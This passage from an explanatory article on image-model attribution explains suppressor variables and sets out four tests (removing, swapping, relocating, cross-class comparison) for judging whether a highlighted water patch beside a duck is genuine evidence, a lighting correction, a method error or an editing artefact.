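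They are also right about the practical danger. A reader who sees the wall highlighted for "chicken" will probably assume that chickens are often photographed in front of walls like this. A developer who then trained the model to ignore walls would make it worse. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. An auditor can't tell from the attribution score alone whether the model is using the attribute as evidence about the applicant or removing its effect from another measurement.

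It is unclear how often suppressors affect explanations of real photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

### Testing one highlighted patch

Suppose an explanation highlights a patch of water beside a duck. Four tests can help to identify what the water is doing, preferably repeated on many pictures:

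1. **Remove it.** Drop the patch if the model is a transformer, and compare the effect with that of dropping random background patches. Then drop all the water, in case the patches are redundant.
2. **Swap it.** Replace the water with water from another duck picture, then with dry ground from a chicken picture, keeping the brightness the same. Then try water of a different brightness.
3. **Move the duck.** Compare ducks on other lakes with ducks in farmyards, ideally in real photographs. If the duck has to be pasted, paste it onto another lake as well, as a control for the editing, and match the light.
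4. **Compare across classes.** Count how often water appears with each class, and check whether removing it lowers the score for "duck" alone or also for "swan" and "coot".

The table shows how the "duck" score should respond in four simple cases.

| What explains the highlight | Remove all water | Other water, same brightness | Dry ground, same brightness | Water, different brightness | Real duck in a farmyard | Water more common with ducks? |
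|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error of the method | same | same | same | same | same | yes or no |
| Water is evidence for "duck" | falls | same | falls | same | falls | usually yes |
| Water corrects for the light | changes | same | same | changes | same | no |
| The model reacts to the editing | changes | changes | changes | changes | same | yes or no |

Real results will be less tidy, since the model can use the same water both as evidence and to help correct for the light. An unchanged score after the water is removed also does not prove that the highlight is an error. If the duck is in plain view, the score may be so high that removing the water makes no difference, even though the model would depend on the water if the duck were half hidden. Repeating the tests on pictures with less certain predictions can reveal this dependence. Attention maps need separate treatment because a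 late layer may store information about the duck at the water's position.

When the duck is moved to a new background, it also helps to record which wrong class the model predicts. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that accuracy can drop on unusual backgrounds because the model confuses similar classes, rather than because it relies on the background. If the model labels the duck in the farmyard a chicken, the scene is a likely cause, but if it labels the duck a goose, it may have trouble telling the two birds apart.

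Comparing classes shows what the water is evidence for. If removing it lowers the scores for "duck", "swan" and "coot" equally but doesn't lower the score for "chicken", the water helps the model distinguish waterbirds from chickens but not from each other. An explanation of why the model chose "duck" over "chicken" should then include the water, while an explanation of why it chose "duck" over "swan" should leave it out.

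If the water turns out to be evidence for "duck", the explanation was right to highlight it, but the developer still has to decide whether to change the model. Clark and colleagues point out that relying on such an association does harm when the association changes between training and use. Images from a camera fixed above a pond will nearly always show ducks with water, whereas a phone app for identifying birds will also get pictures of ducks on lawns.
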